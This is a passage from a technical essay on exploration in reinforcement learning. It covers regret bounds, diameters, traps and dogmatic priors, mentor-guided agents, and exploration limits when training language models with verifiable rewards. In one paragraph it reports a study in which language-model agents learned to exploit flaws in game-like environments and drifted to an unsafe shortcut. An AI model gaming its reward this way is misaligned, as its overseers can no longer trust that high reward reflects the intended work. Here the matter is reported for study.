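The condition on UCB can't be enough by itself, because UCBVI's bonus shrinks like 1/√n, a power of the number of visits, and its regret bound still covers every problem of a given size, including long chains. The deciding factor is the size of the bonus before the first visit. In the October version, Parikh and colleagues give their UCB strategy a bonus equal to a fixed multiple of an uncertainty width. At an unvisited pair, this bonus stays the same however long the system runs. UCB1's guarantee doesn't carry over, because it relies on a bonus that keeps growing while the learner neglects an action.

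The May definition of a passive policy, as one that depends only on the current state and current beliefs, is also too broad. A Bayes-optimal policy plans ahead for what it will learn, yet it depends only on the state, its beliefs and the time left. Suppose two agents believe the last room has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 1.0 and a 90% chance of giving 0.5. A posterior-mean agent expects 0.45 from the walk and 0.60 from leaving, so it leaves every time. A Bayes-optimal agent with n episodes left expects 0.60n from always leaving and 0.63n − 0.18 from checking the room once and then acting on what it finds, so it checks the room whenever n is at least seven.

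The October version no longer counts UCB and posterior sampling as passive, so its claim is narrower and easier to defend. Parikh and colleagues' theorem on losses that grow with the square of time under hidden drift covers only two strategies: following the simulator's original policy, and refitting the simulator to that policy's own data. Both always take the action that currently looks best, so the theorems for posterior sampling and optimism don't apply to them.

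### Resets and travel time

Many regret theorems for exploring learners require the problem to restart after a fixed number of decisions, which limits how long any one mistake can matter. Agrawal and Jia (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learner and the benchmark policy also begin each episode in the same state. Without restarts, the benchmark may follow a completely different path and earn its reward in states far from the learner's.

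For such systems, the usual replacement for resets is a finite diameter D, the average time needed to travel between the hardest pair of states to connect. With π standing for a policy, the formula is

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

A problem is communicating if D is finite, so that the learner can get from any state to any other. Regret after T steps is then

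R(T) = Tλ* − (total reward earned),

where λ* is the best long-run average reward per step. In a communicating problem, λ* is the same from every starting state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting in the worst state instead of the best one costs at most D in total, because the learner could travel to the better state and carry on from there.

A delivery robot can fall into a ditch, and each minute it is there it climbs out with probability q. With two states (S = 2) and two actions (A = 2), the diameter D is about 1/q. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the UCRL2 regret bound of DS√(AT) is below T only after D²S²A = 8D² minutes.

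| Chance of climbing out per minute | Diameter | Time before the bound is below T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 minutes | 56 days |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 minutes | 1,500 years |
| 0 | Infinite | Never |

A better algorithm can't remove the diameter altogether, because the lower bound of √(DSAT) also contains it.

Posterior sampling also has a guarantee of this kind, and it holds in every communicating problem, not just on average over a prior. *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) originally gave a bound of about D√(SAT) for T of at least S⁵A. The journal version gives a weaker bound of about DS√(AT), the same order as UCRL2's. With 100 states, the weaker bound is ten times as large, so the learner needs a hundred times as long to reach the same guaranteed average loss.

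Unlike ordinary posterior sampling, Agrawal and Jia's algorithm takes about S draws of the transition probabilities from a widened posterior for each state-action pair it has visited often enough, then plans with the most favourable combination. It keeps that policy until its visits to some pair have doubled. With 10 states, 2 actions and a million decisions, it changes policy at most about 400 times, compared with up to a million for a learner that redraws at every step. Agrawal and Jia say it isn't clear whether the extra draws are necessary or only make the proof work.

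### States that no policy can reach

A designer often lists states that can't occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a car on a hill, described by position and speed, where some combinations are physically impossible. If one listed state can't be reached, the diameter is infinite and UCRL2's bound no longer applies.

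Optimism can then do harm. For example, a warehouse robot has two actions, A and B, that pay 0.6 and 0.5 and leave it where it is. Its map also shows a sealed room, which it optimistically assumes pays 1 forever. However many times an action fails to take the robot there, the data can't rule out a small chance that the next try will. Over an unlimited future, even a tiny chance per try would eventually get the robot in, so both actions appear to have a long-run average payoff of 1. UCRL2 then prefers the action that seems likely to reach the room sooner, which favours the one it has tried less. By a rough calculation, the robot takes B about 40% of the time forever and loses about 0.04 per decision, while a greedy robot that knew the two payoffs would always take A and lose nothing.

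Fruit and colleagues limit the optimism. Once the agent has tried an action often enough for the time elapsed, it stops allowing for moves to states it has never seen. Regret then grows more slowly than time, and the diameter in the bound covers only the states the agent can travel between. But the agent has no sure way to tell an unreachable state from one that is hard to reach. Fruit and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first incurring linear regret for a period exponential in the size of the problem.

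### Wrong models and changing worlds

A learner can satisfy every condition on states and resets and still fail because none of its candidate models is true. Suppose a shop earns 0.6 on a day when it closes early. If it stays open late, it earns nothing on the first evening, because nobody knows it is open, and 1.0 on each consecutive late evening after that. The owner uses UCB1, which treats "early" and "late" as two actions with fixed average rewards. UCB1 occasionally tries a late evening, but each one earns 0 and lowers the score for "late", so the shop closes early the next day. It never stays open late twice in a row. UCB1 explores as designed, but the shop earns about 0.6 a day when it could earn 1.0.

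UCB1's theorem guarantees its regret bound only when each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Parikh and colleagues study a similar mismatch, in which a simulator treats the system as fully observed but real outcomes also depend on an unrecorded variable. They note that free evidence can't lower the expected reward of a Bayesian with a correct model, but that this guarantee fails when the beliefs are misspecified.

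The world may also change after the learner has finished most of its exploring. In the earlier example, actions A and B have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. By round one million, UCB1 tries B only about once every 16,000 rounds. If B's rate then jumps to 0.8, the learner can lose about 3,200 successes before it next tries B, compared with a regret bound of about 550 for the whole first million rounds.

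A learner can prepare for such changes by gradually forgetting old observations. The October procedure from Parikh and colleagues does this with a memory rate, which discounts them by a fixed fraction each period. If the simulator's figure counts as 25 observations and the learner has visited a pair 475 times, the uncertainty width is 5% of its starting value. With a memory rate of 1% a day and no further visits, the width returns to half its starting value after 293 days. The learner then has a reason to check the pair again, but it also keeps checking when nothing has changed. Forgetting doesn't help in the case of the late-opening shop, which requires a better model of how one evening affects the next.

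### Bounds larger than the possible loss

A long-run guarantee may be useless over the time an operator has. Parikh and colleagues simulate vending machines that choose among six order quantities once a day. With 20 stock levels and a diameter of, say, 5 days, the UCRL2 bound falls below T only after D²S²A = 60,000 days, or about 164 years. This again omits constants and logarithms, which would make it longer. The lower bound of √(DSAT) falls below T after 600 days, so a much better guarantee may be possible.

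A learner can do well even when its regret bound is uninformative. UCRL2 might run a vending machine well within months, especially if many machines share their data, but the theorem doesn't give the operator a reason to expect this.

Guarantees that average over a prior can also fail to protect the learner when the prior gives the true world very little weight. So if an operator trusts a simulator too much, the theorem can hold even though the learner never leaves the entrance.

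### Low regret against a weak benchmark

Regret is measured against a benchmark, so an agent can have low regret against a weak benchmark and still earn much less than it could. If we compare the greedy ten-room agent only with plans that stop before the last room, it has zero regret, because leaving at once is the best of those plans. But it still earns 0.30 less per episode than it could.

In a changing world, the usual benchmark for bandits, the best single action, can be weak in the same way. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.6 throughout the run, while B gives 0.2 in the first half and 0.9 in the second. B averages 0.55, so A is the best single action, and a learner that always takes A has no regret. Switching from A to B halfway would average 0.75, or 0.15 more per round. For this reason, Parikh and colleagues define regret against the best sequence of policies, which may change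 over time.

In their simulations, however, they report a different figure, the margin

100 × (V(strategy) − V(simulator's policy)) / V(simulator's policy).

The simulator's policy is a sensible reference for a company that already uses it. In their model, no strategy can beat this policy as long as the simulator is correct, so it is then the strongest possible reference. They acknowledge that it may be far from the best after a change. In the ten rooms, the simulator's policy is to leave at the entrance for a reward of 0.60. An agent that found a side door with a reward of 0.63 would beat that policy by a margin of 5%, but would still earn 0.27 less than the full walk.

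An operator can measure the margin between two policies by running both, but usually can't measure regret against the best policy, because that regret depends on rewards the operator has never seen. Researchers can calculate regret in a simulation because they wrote its rules, but an operator who sees steady earnings in a real system can't conclude that regret is low.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

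The most serious failure happens when the learner can't return from a bad choice. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every day, the other leads to a room that gives none, and neither room has an exit. In world A the good room is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. Because the learner can't try both doors, any exploration strategy picks the wrong one with probability at least one half in at least one of these worlds. Its expected regret there is at least T/2 after T days.

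Some theorists therefore use a criterion called asymptotic optimality, which requires the learner's expected future reward to approach the most that any policy could earn from the learner's current position. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that a version of posterior sampling meets this criterion on average in a very wide range of environments. But a learner locked in the empty room also meets it, because no policy can earn anything there. To prove that regret also grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes.

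Some work on ordinary Markov decision processes uses a similar definition. According to Agrawal and Jia, Strehl and Littman compare the learner with an optimal policy along the states the learner visits. Under this definition, regret stops growing after the learner chooses the wrong door, even though the learner loses 1 a day compared with having chosen the other door. For the retailer, bankruptcy is the equivalent of the empty room, and Parikh and colleagues stress that the real system runs only once.

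### Dogmatic priors

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a learner is not guaranteed to avoid both kinds of error even if it fully accounts for the value of information and the risk of disaster. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior weight to every computable environment, so it rules out no computable truth. AIXI takes the Bayes-optimal action, which accounts for what it might learn.

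A dogmatic prior can keep an agent following any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as the agent expects more than some small amount of reward from continuing, it never deviates, so it never tests whether deviating would end its rewards.

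Suppose the ten-room agent believes with probability q that entering the first room will end all its future rewards, and is certain that otherwise the last room gives a reward of 1.0. With n episodes left, walking to the last room every time has an expected total reward of (1 − q) × 0.90n, and leaving every time earns 0.60n. The agent leaves if q is more than one third, however large n is, because a longer future increases the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion. Leaving earns 0.60 whether or not the threat is real, so q never changes.

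Given its beliefs, this agent isn't making a mistake. Its designer could make the prior less dogmatic, but would need some reason to think the threat is false. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This includes the policy of always leaving at the entrance, so Pareto optimality doesn't protect the agent.

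A posterior-sampling agent would escape the false threat. If q is 0.999, it draws the harmless world once in 1,000 episodes on average, and then it walks. But if the threat is real, the agent walks just as soon, on average, and loses all its future rewards.

### Exploring until something breaks

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter study agents that are guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. Incapacitated means, roughly, that the agent has lost nearly all power to bring about its own destruction.

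The proof relies on pairs of worlds with the same record. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. In the real world, a button destroys the agent. In another computable world, everything has been the same so far, but the button gives the highest possible reward forever.
2. To become optimal in the second world, the agent must eventually press the button.
3. Until it does, the agent has the same information in both worlds and presses with the same probability. It therefore presses in the real world too.

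The assumption about the environment is that the agent's reward isn't already close to the highest possible, because otherwise the reward in the second world couldn't be much higher.

Pressing less and less often doesn't solve the problem. If the agent presses with probability 1/t in each round t from the second onwards, the chance that it still hasn't pressed after T rounds is 1/T, which falls to zero as T grows. If it presses with probability 1/t² instead, it has a 50% chance of never pressing. This means it has a 50% chance of surviving in the real world and a 50% chance of never finding the reward in the other world. The two probabilities have to be equal because the agent can't tell the worlds apart.

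One objection is that the guarantee is too strong, since a designer rarely needs an agent that does well in every computable environment. If the designer knows that nothing good lies at the bottom of the stairs, the agent can leave out the worlds where something does, and it no longer has a reason to jump. This objection is sound when the designer has such knowledge, but the risk is then that the chosen models leave out the true world. An agent that wrongly rules out a reward in the last room won't walk there either.

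Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores by handing control to a mentor, so it never has to try an action merely because the action is untried. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. They prove that Mentee's performance comes to at least match the mentor's.

Vanessa Kosoy gives a regret bound for a related method in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Her learner uses posterior sampling with an added rule for deciding which actions to leave to an adviser. The bound doesn't require resets or a trap-free environment, but so far it covers only Markov decision processes with finitely many states, actions and candidate models.

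Plaut and colleagues show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that, in general, a learner that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that the learner's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both shrink towards zero if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and the learner can apply advice to similar situations.

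How much a mentor helps with the reachability gap depends on where the mentor goes. If the ten-room agent's mentor knows what the last room holds, a single demonstration closes the gap of 0.30. If the mentor, like the agent, believes that the last room gives a reward of 0.5, both leave at the entrance. The agent then matches its mentor's 0.60, as the guarantee requires, but the gap remains 0.30.

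## Does the same gap limit the training of language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, the model is a softmax policy, and one response is an episode of hundreds or thousands of decisions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a maths problem, or runs tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model learns only from its own attempts, so it can't be rewarded for a solution it never writes.

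### When every attempt fails

A widely used method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give its learning signal for attempt i, called the advantage, as

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

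Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *LatentRevise* (2026) points out that the failed attempts then give the update no useful direction.

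*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which this happened with every group. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model couldn't do the task at all.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Average number of groups until one has a success |
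|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

If a training run goes through its problems 20 times, with 16 attempts each time, a problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a 27% chance of producing at least one success. The loss is local only in the strict sense, as it is for any pair that a policy almost never visits.

The table assumes that the success rate stays fixed until the first success. But the same weights produce the answers to every problem, so training on easier problems can raise the success rate on a hard one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for early signs of such a change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps. When the model failed at a problem, its next-token predictions near the start of the response were usually less certain if it later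 solved that problem than if it never did.

Their method uses this pattern to give failed attempts different penalties, so that a group still affects training when every attempt in it fails. It raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and by 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME. Each test set has 30 problems, so the gains amount to three problems in 2024 and two in 2025.

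The evidence for the early signs is weaker. Zhu and colleagues compared two continuations of the same run, testing each training problem with 64 attempts. In the continuation they call good, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the bad one, the figures were 118 and 103. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% would be solved at least once in 64 attempts 47% of the time, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

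### The reachability barrier

The problem can be worse for agents that take many steps, such as models that search the web. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, describe it with two quantities. Ψ(s) is the highest chance of success that any policy could have from state s. M_t is the average of Ψ over the states that the current policy π reaches at step t:

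M_t = E_π[Ψ(s_t)].

The policy's own success rate can't exceed the value of M at the end of the episode. A reachability barrier is a short run of steps over which M falls to a small fraction of its earlier value, after which it stays low.

In the ten-room example, success means reaching the last room. Ψ is 1 while the agent is inside the building and 0 once it has left. For the greedy agent, M falls from 1 to 0 at the first decision. For an agent that tosses a coin at each step, M halves with each toss and ends at 1/1,024.

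Ji and colleagues' claim that more attempts can't overcome a barrier is true of the greedy agent but too strong for a language model. If M falls to a thousandth of its earlier value, a few thousand attempts may well include one that gets past the barrier. Ji and colleagues also count a task as within reach if at least one of K attempts succeeds, so the boundary between tasks within reach and those out of reach depends on K.

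Their remedy uses lists of actions that led to a correct answer, such as search queries and page visits, without the reasoning behind them:

1. The model makes eight attempts without help. If any of them succeeds, training continues as usual.
2. If all eight fail, the program adds the first k actions from the list to the prompt as a suggested plan. It uses binary search to find the smallest k that produces a success.
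3. The model trains on the guided and unguided attempts together. For guided attempts, the update takes into account how likely each token would have been without the plan, so that the model learns to act without one.

The training set had 2,000 questions, each used about once. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's percentage of correct answers on four sets of web-search questions.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
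|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Imitation of a stronger model, then reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with action guidance | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 |

Guidance worked best when it came only after a failed group. When Ji and colleagues removed this restriction, the WebWalkerQA score fell from 39.9% to 23.8%.

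Another of their experiments helps show how much of the gain came from reaching new states. The model made its attempts without a plan but learned to imitate the token probabilities it would have had with one, so it got information from the plan while staying in its usual states. This version scored 36.9% on GAIA, 30.3% on WebWalkerQA and 26.0% on XBench. Reaching new states seems to have helped on two of the three tests, but on WebWalkerQA the model achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary training without it.

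The plans came from a search model with 30 billion parameters. The method is also meant to work with records of everyday human actions, which may contain more mistakes. With 10% irrelevant actions mixed in, the scores hardly changed, but with 20% the GAIA score fell to 29.1%.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If a model learns only from its own successes, RLVR may mostly make it more reliable at things it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training. They used pass@k, with k as high as 1,024, on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals generally overtook them when given enough attempts. The table shows one model's results on 821 maths problems it hadn't trained on.

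| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both columns can be right because they are sensitive to changes on different problems. For example, if training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

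On the 2024 AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's responses beat the model it started from at every k.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would reach a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one set of school maths problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

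However, training doesn't always reduce coverage. After 150 steps, one of the six training algorithms compared had a pass@256 of 69.7% on the problems in the table, slightly above the original model's 69.1%. The clear decline came with further training.

### Replies from longer and more selective training

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training has extended a model's abilities if the model can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before, given the same large number of attempts.

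In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report such an extension in a trillion-parameter model trained for thousands of steps. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that the model first discovers solutions during training and then learns to produce them more reliably. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89% on the 2024 AIME.

Some of an early rise in accuracy may come from learning how to present an answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that formatting changed first and reasoning improved more slowly. After another 2,000 training steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But when the researchers took 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

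Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a small increase in p changes it at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

If one attempt in eight succeeds, we can estimate p as 1/8. Pass@256 is then practically 1, so further training on that problem can't raise it. But the training still makes the model's responses less varied, which can reduce its chances of solving other problems.

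Researchers tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. After training, the model solved some of them, but it no longer solved a larger number of problems that it had solved before. Failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, since a problem with a 0.5% success rate has a 28% chance of the same result.

Their experiment on the training itself is stronger evidence. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult test sets. GRPO would learn nothing from these groups because it subtracts the group's average reward, so they skipped that step and gave each failure a reward of −1. This lowers the probability of the failed responses and leaves more probability for other responses.

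For example, a model might use method A 98% of the time, method B 1.9% and method C, the only correct one, 0.1%. If penalties push A down to 50% and the others grow in proportion, C rises to 2.5%. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts then rises from 1.6% to 33%. Penalties help much less if there are thousands of wrong methods to rule out.

A refined version of this approach raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. GRPO scored slightly higher on pass@1, with 10.8% against 9.9%. These results all come from one model and one training set.

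Results in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) suggest that the loss of variety is avoidable. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but left pass@256 almost unchanged (61.6% before, 61.4% after). They then had the original model write each response, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was only about 4% of tokens.

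The combination kept most of the gain, with a pass@1 of 19.0%, and had a pass@256 of 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the original isn't. The experiment also doesn't prove that training created new abilities, because the combination is a different policy from either model.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues made. RLVR can make new problems solvable, at least within a fixed number of attempts. But ordinary training focuses mostly on problems the model already solves sometimes, and over time the model may lose more solutions than it gains.

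### Coverage by the starting model

If a correct response requires 20 key choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each choice right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. A better starting model can therefore make correct responses much easier to find.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes this precise with a coverage coefficient. Roughly, this is how many times more likely the target policy is than the starting model to give a response, averaged over the target's responses. If the target always gives one response, and the starting model gives it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is a million.

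The paper constructs problems in which only one response is good and the starting model rarely gives it. The model would give it often only if its parameters pointed in almost exactly the right direction. A learner can either search parameter settings blindly, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of parameters, or keep sampling from the starting model until the good response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient.

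This lower bound applies to the number of samples drawn from the model, and therefore to computing time, but not to the number of answers someone has to check. A well-designed exploration bonus might reduce that second number, but ranking the responses a model has already written doesn't help if none of them is good.

### Tying training to a reference policy

Greedy sampling can be enough if training includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. A common penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. The best policy under this combined objective gives response y a probability proportional to

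π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy and r(y) is the reward.

Here, a greedy learner estimates the rewards from its data and samples from the policy that would be best if its estimates were right. If rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, the exponential factor is always between 1 and e^(1/β). After we rescale the probabilities to sum to one, the probabilities of a given response under any two such policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The greedy learner therefore keeps getting data on every response the best policy gives often, and this data corrects its errors without an exploration bonus.

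The coverage comes from the penalty together with the limit on rewards, whereas some greedy learners in bandit problems get it from varied contexts. This coverage doesn't make rare solutions easy to find, because a strong penalty prevents even the best permitted policy from using them. The table shows this for a problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts.

| β | Largest ratio between two policies, e^(2/β) | Success rate of the best policy under the penalty |
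|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 99.8% |

With β = 1, the greedy learner's data cover everything the best permitted policy does, but that policy almost never solves the problem. Lowering β to 0.05 allows the best permitted policy to solve it nearly every time, but makes the coverage guarantee too weak to be useful.

Practical systems tend to use a very weak penalty or none. Ji and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero. We can therefore infer little about such systems from the mathematical guarantee, and their coverage depends mainly on how often the starting model happens to succeed.

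### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For choices with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p, and its exponential is roughly the number of options the policy is choosing between. That number is 2 for two equally likely tokens and 1.06 for two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%.

RLVR tends to lower entropy. Zhang and colleagues cite *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) for the finding that the drop can be sharp. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, 16 responses to the same problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterwards. A likely cause is that a common solution appears in more attempts than an equally good rare one, so it gets more reinforcement. Once the rare solution no longer appears in the attempts, it gets no reinforcement.

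Training by imitation can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs before reinforcement learning starts. *Solvent* (2026) trained a model to plan the synthesis of chemical compounds, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. Going through the examples three times instead of once raised the model's initial success rate from 26.4% to 32.9% but lowered its entropy. After reinforcement learning, the model that had seen the examples three times reached only 47.4%, while the one that had seen them once reached 53.4% despite its lower initial score.

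A penalty for leaving the reference policy sometimes prevents the collapse. In tests by Tang and colleagues on a 104-billion-parameter model, removing the penalty caused entropy to collapse and the reward to crash. But when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty to their training, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably. The crash in the larger model also involved growing numerical differences between the software that generated the responses and the software that trained on them, so it may be weak evidence about variety in general.

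### Temperature, bonuses and outside demonstrations

Raising a trained model's sampling temperature restores some randomness but may not recover the lost solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the original model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on their trained model and got the highest pass@256 at 0.6. Both tests changed the temperature only after training, so they don't measure the effect of a higher temperature during training.

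As in the ten rooms, extra randomness also does harm. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of ruining the response, 37% of responses are not ruined. If the chance is 1% per token, only 0.004% are not ruined.

An entropy bonus rewards the model during training for keeping its choices varied. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one on agents that had learned to exploit flaws in small game-like environments. The agents ended up with the same strategies in every environment except one, where they were already doing well. Telling the agent to explore delayed its move to an unsafe shortcut but didn't prevent it. These agents had found a strategy that earned a high reward, though, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where the reward is always zero.

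The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes more directed methods. Novelty bonuses reward a model for trying unfamiliar lines of reasoning. A curriculum starts with easier problems and gradually makes them harder, so that each success brings the next one within reach, as the trail of coins does in the ten rooms.

Varying the prompt can also change behavior across a whole attempt. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a second model uses video of a robot's failed attempt to rewrite the instructions for the next one. The instructions stay the same throughout that attempt, much as posterior sampling keeps one draw for a whole episode. With this method, the robot's policy could learn even on tasks where it had earned no reward at the start.

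Demonstrations from a stronger model can supply solutions that the learner would almost never write itself. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) added a stronger model's attempts to the training of diffusion language models, which fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. The gains were largest on Sudoku. They depended on controlling the length of the stronger model's attempts and processing the rewards for those attempts separately.

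Tang and colleagues found that their 104-billion-parameter model learned at least as well by imitating a teacher model already trained by reinforcement learning as by prolonged reinforcement learning of its own. The teacher had learned without human solutions, so imitation still depended on the teacher's original search.

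## When is deliberate exploration worth its cost?

A language model in training wastes only computing time when it fails at a maths problem, but a retailer that tries a larger order pays for whatever doesn't sell. If demand hasn't changed, the retailer pays for the trial and finds nothing. In the October version of their paper, Parikh and colleagues prove that no method of analysis can reduce this cost below a certain minimum.

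### The detection-price theorem

Suppose a shop's usual order earns 50 a day. A larger order earns 40 if demand is unchanged and 60 if demand has risen. The usual order sells out in both cases, so its sales don't reveal the rise. The shop wants an alarm to detect it. The alarm's size is its chance of going off when demand is unchanged, and its power is its chance of going off when demand has risen.

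As in the proof about identical records, the theorem compares two worlds that differ only at pairs the current policy never visits. In one of them nothing has changed, the current policy is optimal, and every visit to one of those pairs loses at least p. The argument has four steps:

1. Until the learner visits one of these pairs, its record has the same distribution in both worlds. The alarm can therefore behave differently only in runs with at least one such visit.
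2. Power minus size is then at most the probability of at least one visit when nothing has changed.
3. That probability is at most the expected number of visits.
4. Each visit loses at least p, so the expected loss when nothing has changed is at least p × (power − size).

The retailer loses 10 by trying the larger order if demand is unchanged. To run a test with size 0.05 and power 0.8, the retailer must accept an expected loss of at least 10 × (0.8 − 0.05) = 7.5.

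The bound can't be improved if one trial is enough to answer the question. The retailer could try the larger order once with probability 0.75 and raise the alarm if it earns 60. If the retailer doesn't try it, they raise the alarm with probability 0.2. This gives a size of 0.05, a power of 0.8 and an expected loss of exactly 7.5.

Real trials usually cost far more, because one day's sales are rarely enough to show whether demand has changed. If daily earnings have a standard deviation of 40, the retailer needs about 25 trials for a test with the same size and power, and those trials lose a total of 250 if demand hasn't changed.

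The theorem also leaves out the reward lost in getting to the unvisited pair. In a version of the ten-room building where the last room's true reward is 0.5, taking the final step yields 0.11 less than leaving from the ninth room. For the same size and power, the theorem's minimum is about 0.08. But the nine steps needed to get there also reduce the reward, so a full trip loses 0.20, and the true minimum is 0.15.

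A limit on losses therefore also limits what the operator can detect. If the total budget over all reviews is B, and the operator's model is correct when nothing has changed, power can exceed size by at most B/p. A retailer with a budget of 5 could toss a coin to decide whether one shop places the larger order for a day. An alarm based on that test with a size of 0.05 can have a power of at most 0.55.

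### How likely a change has to be

The theorem gives the cost of exploration. Whether exploration is worth that cost depends on how likely a change in demand is and how much the retailer could gain from it. Suppose the retailer has 100 days left and plans to run 25 trials. With a single shop, the trials take 25 days. If the retailer instead has 1,000 similar shops, and demand rises at all of them or none, it can run the trials in one day at 25 of them.

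| | One shop | Chain of 1,000 shops |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if nothing has changed | 263 | 750 |
| Expected gain if demand has risen | 850 | about 792,000 |
| Probability of a rise at which the test breaks even | 24% | 0.1% |

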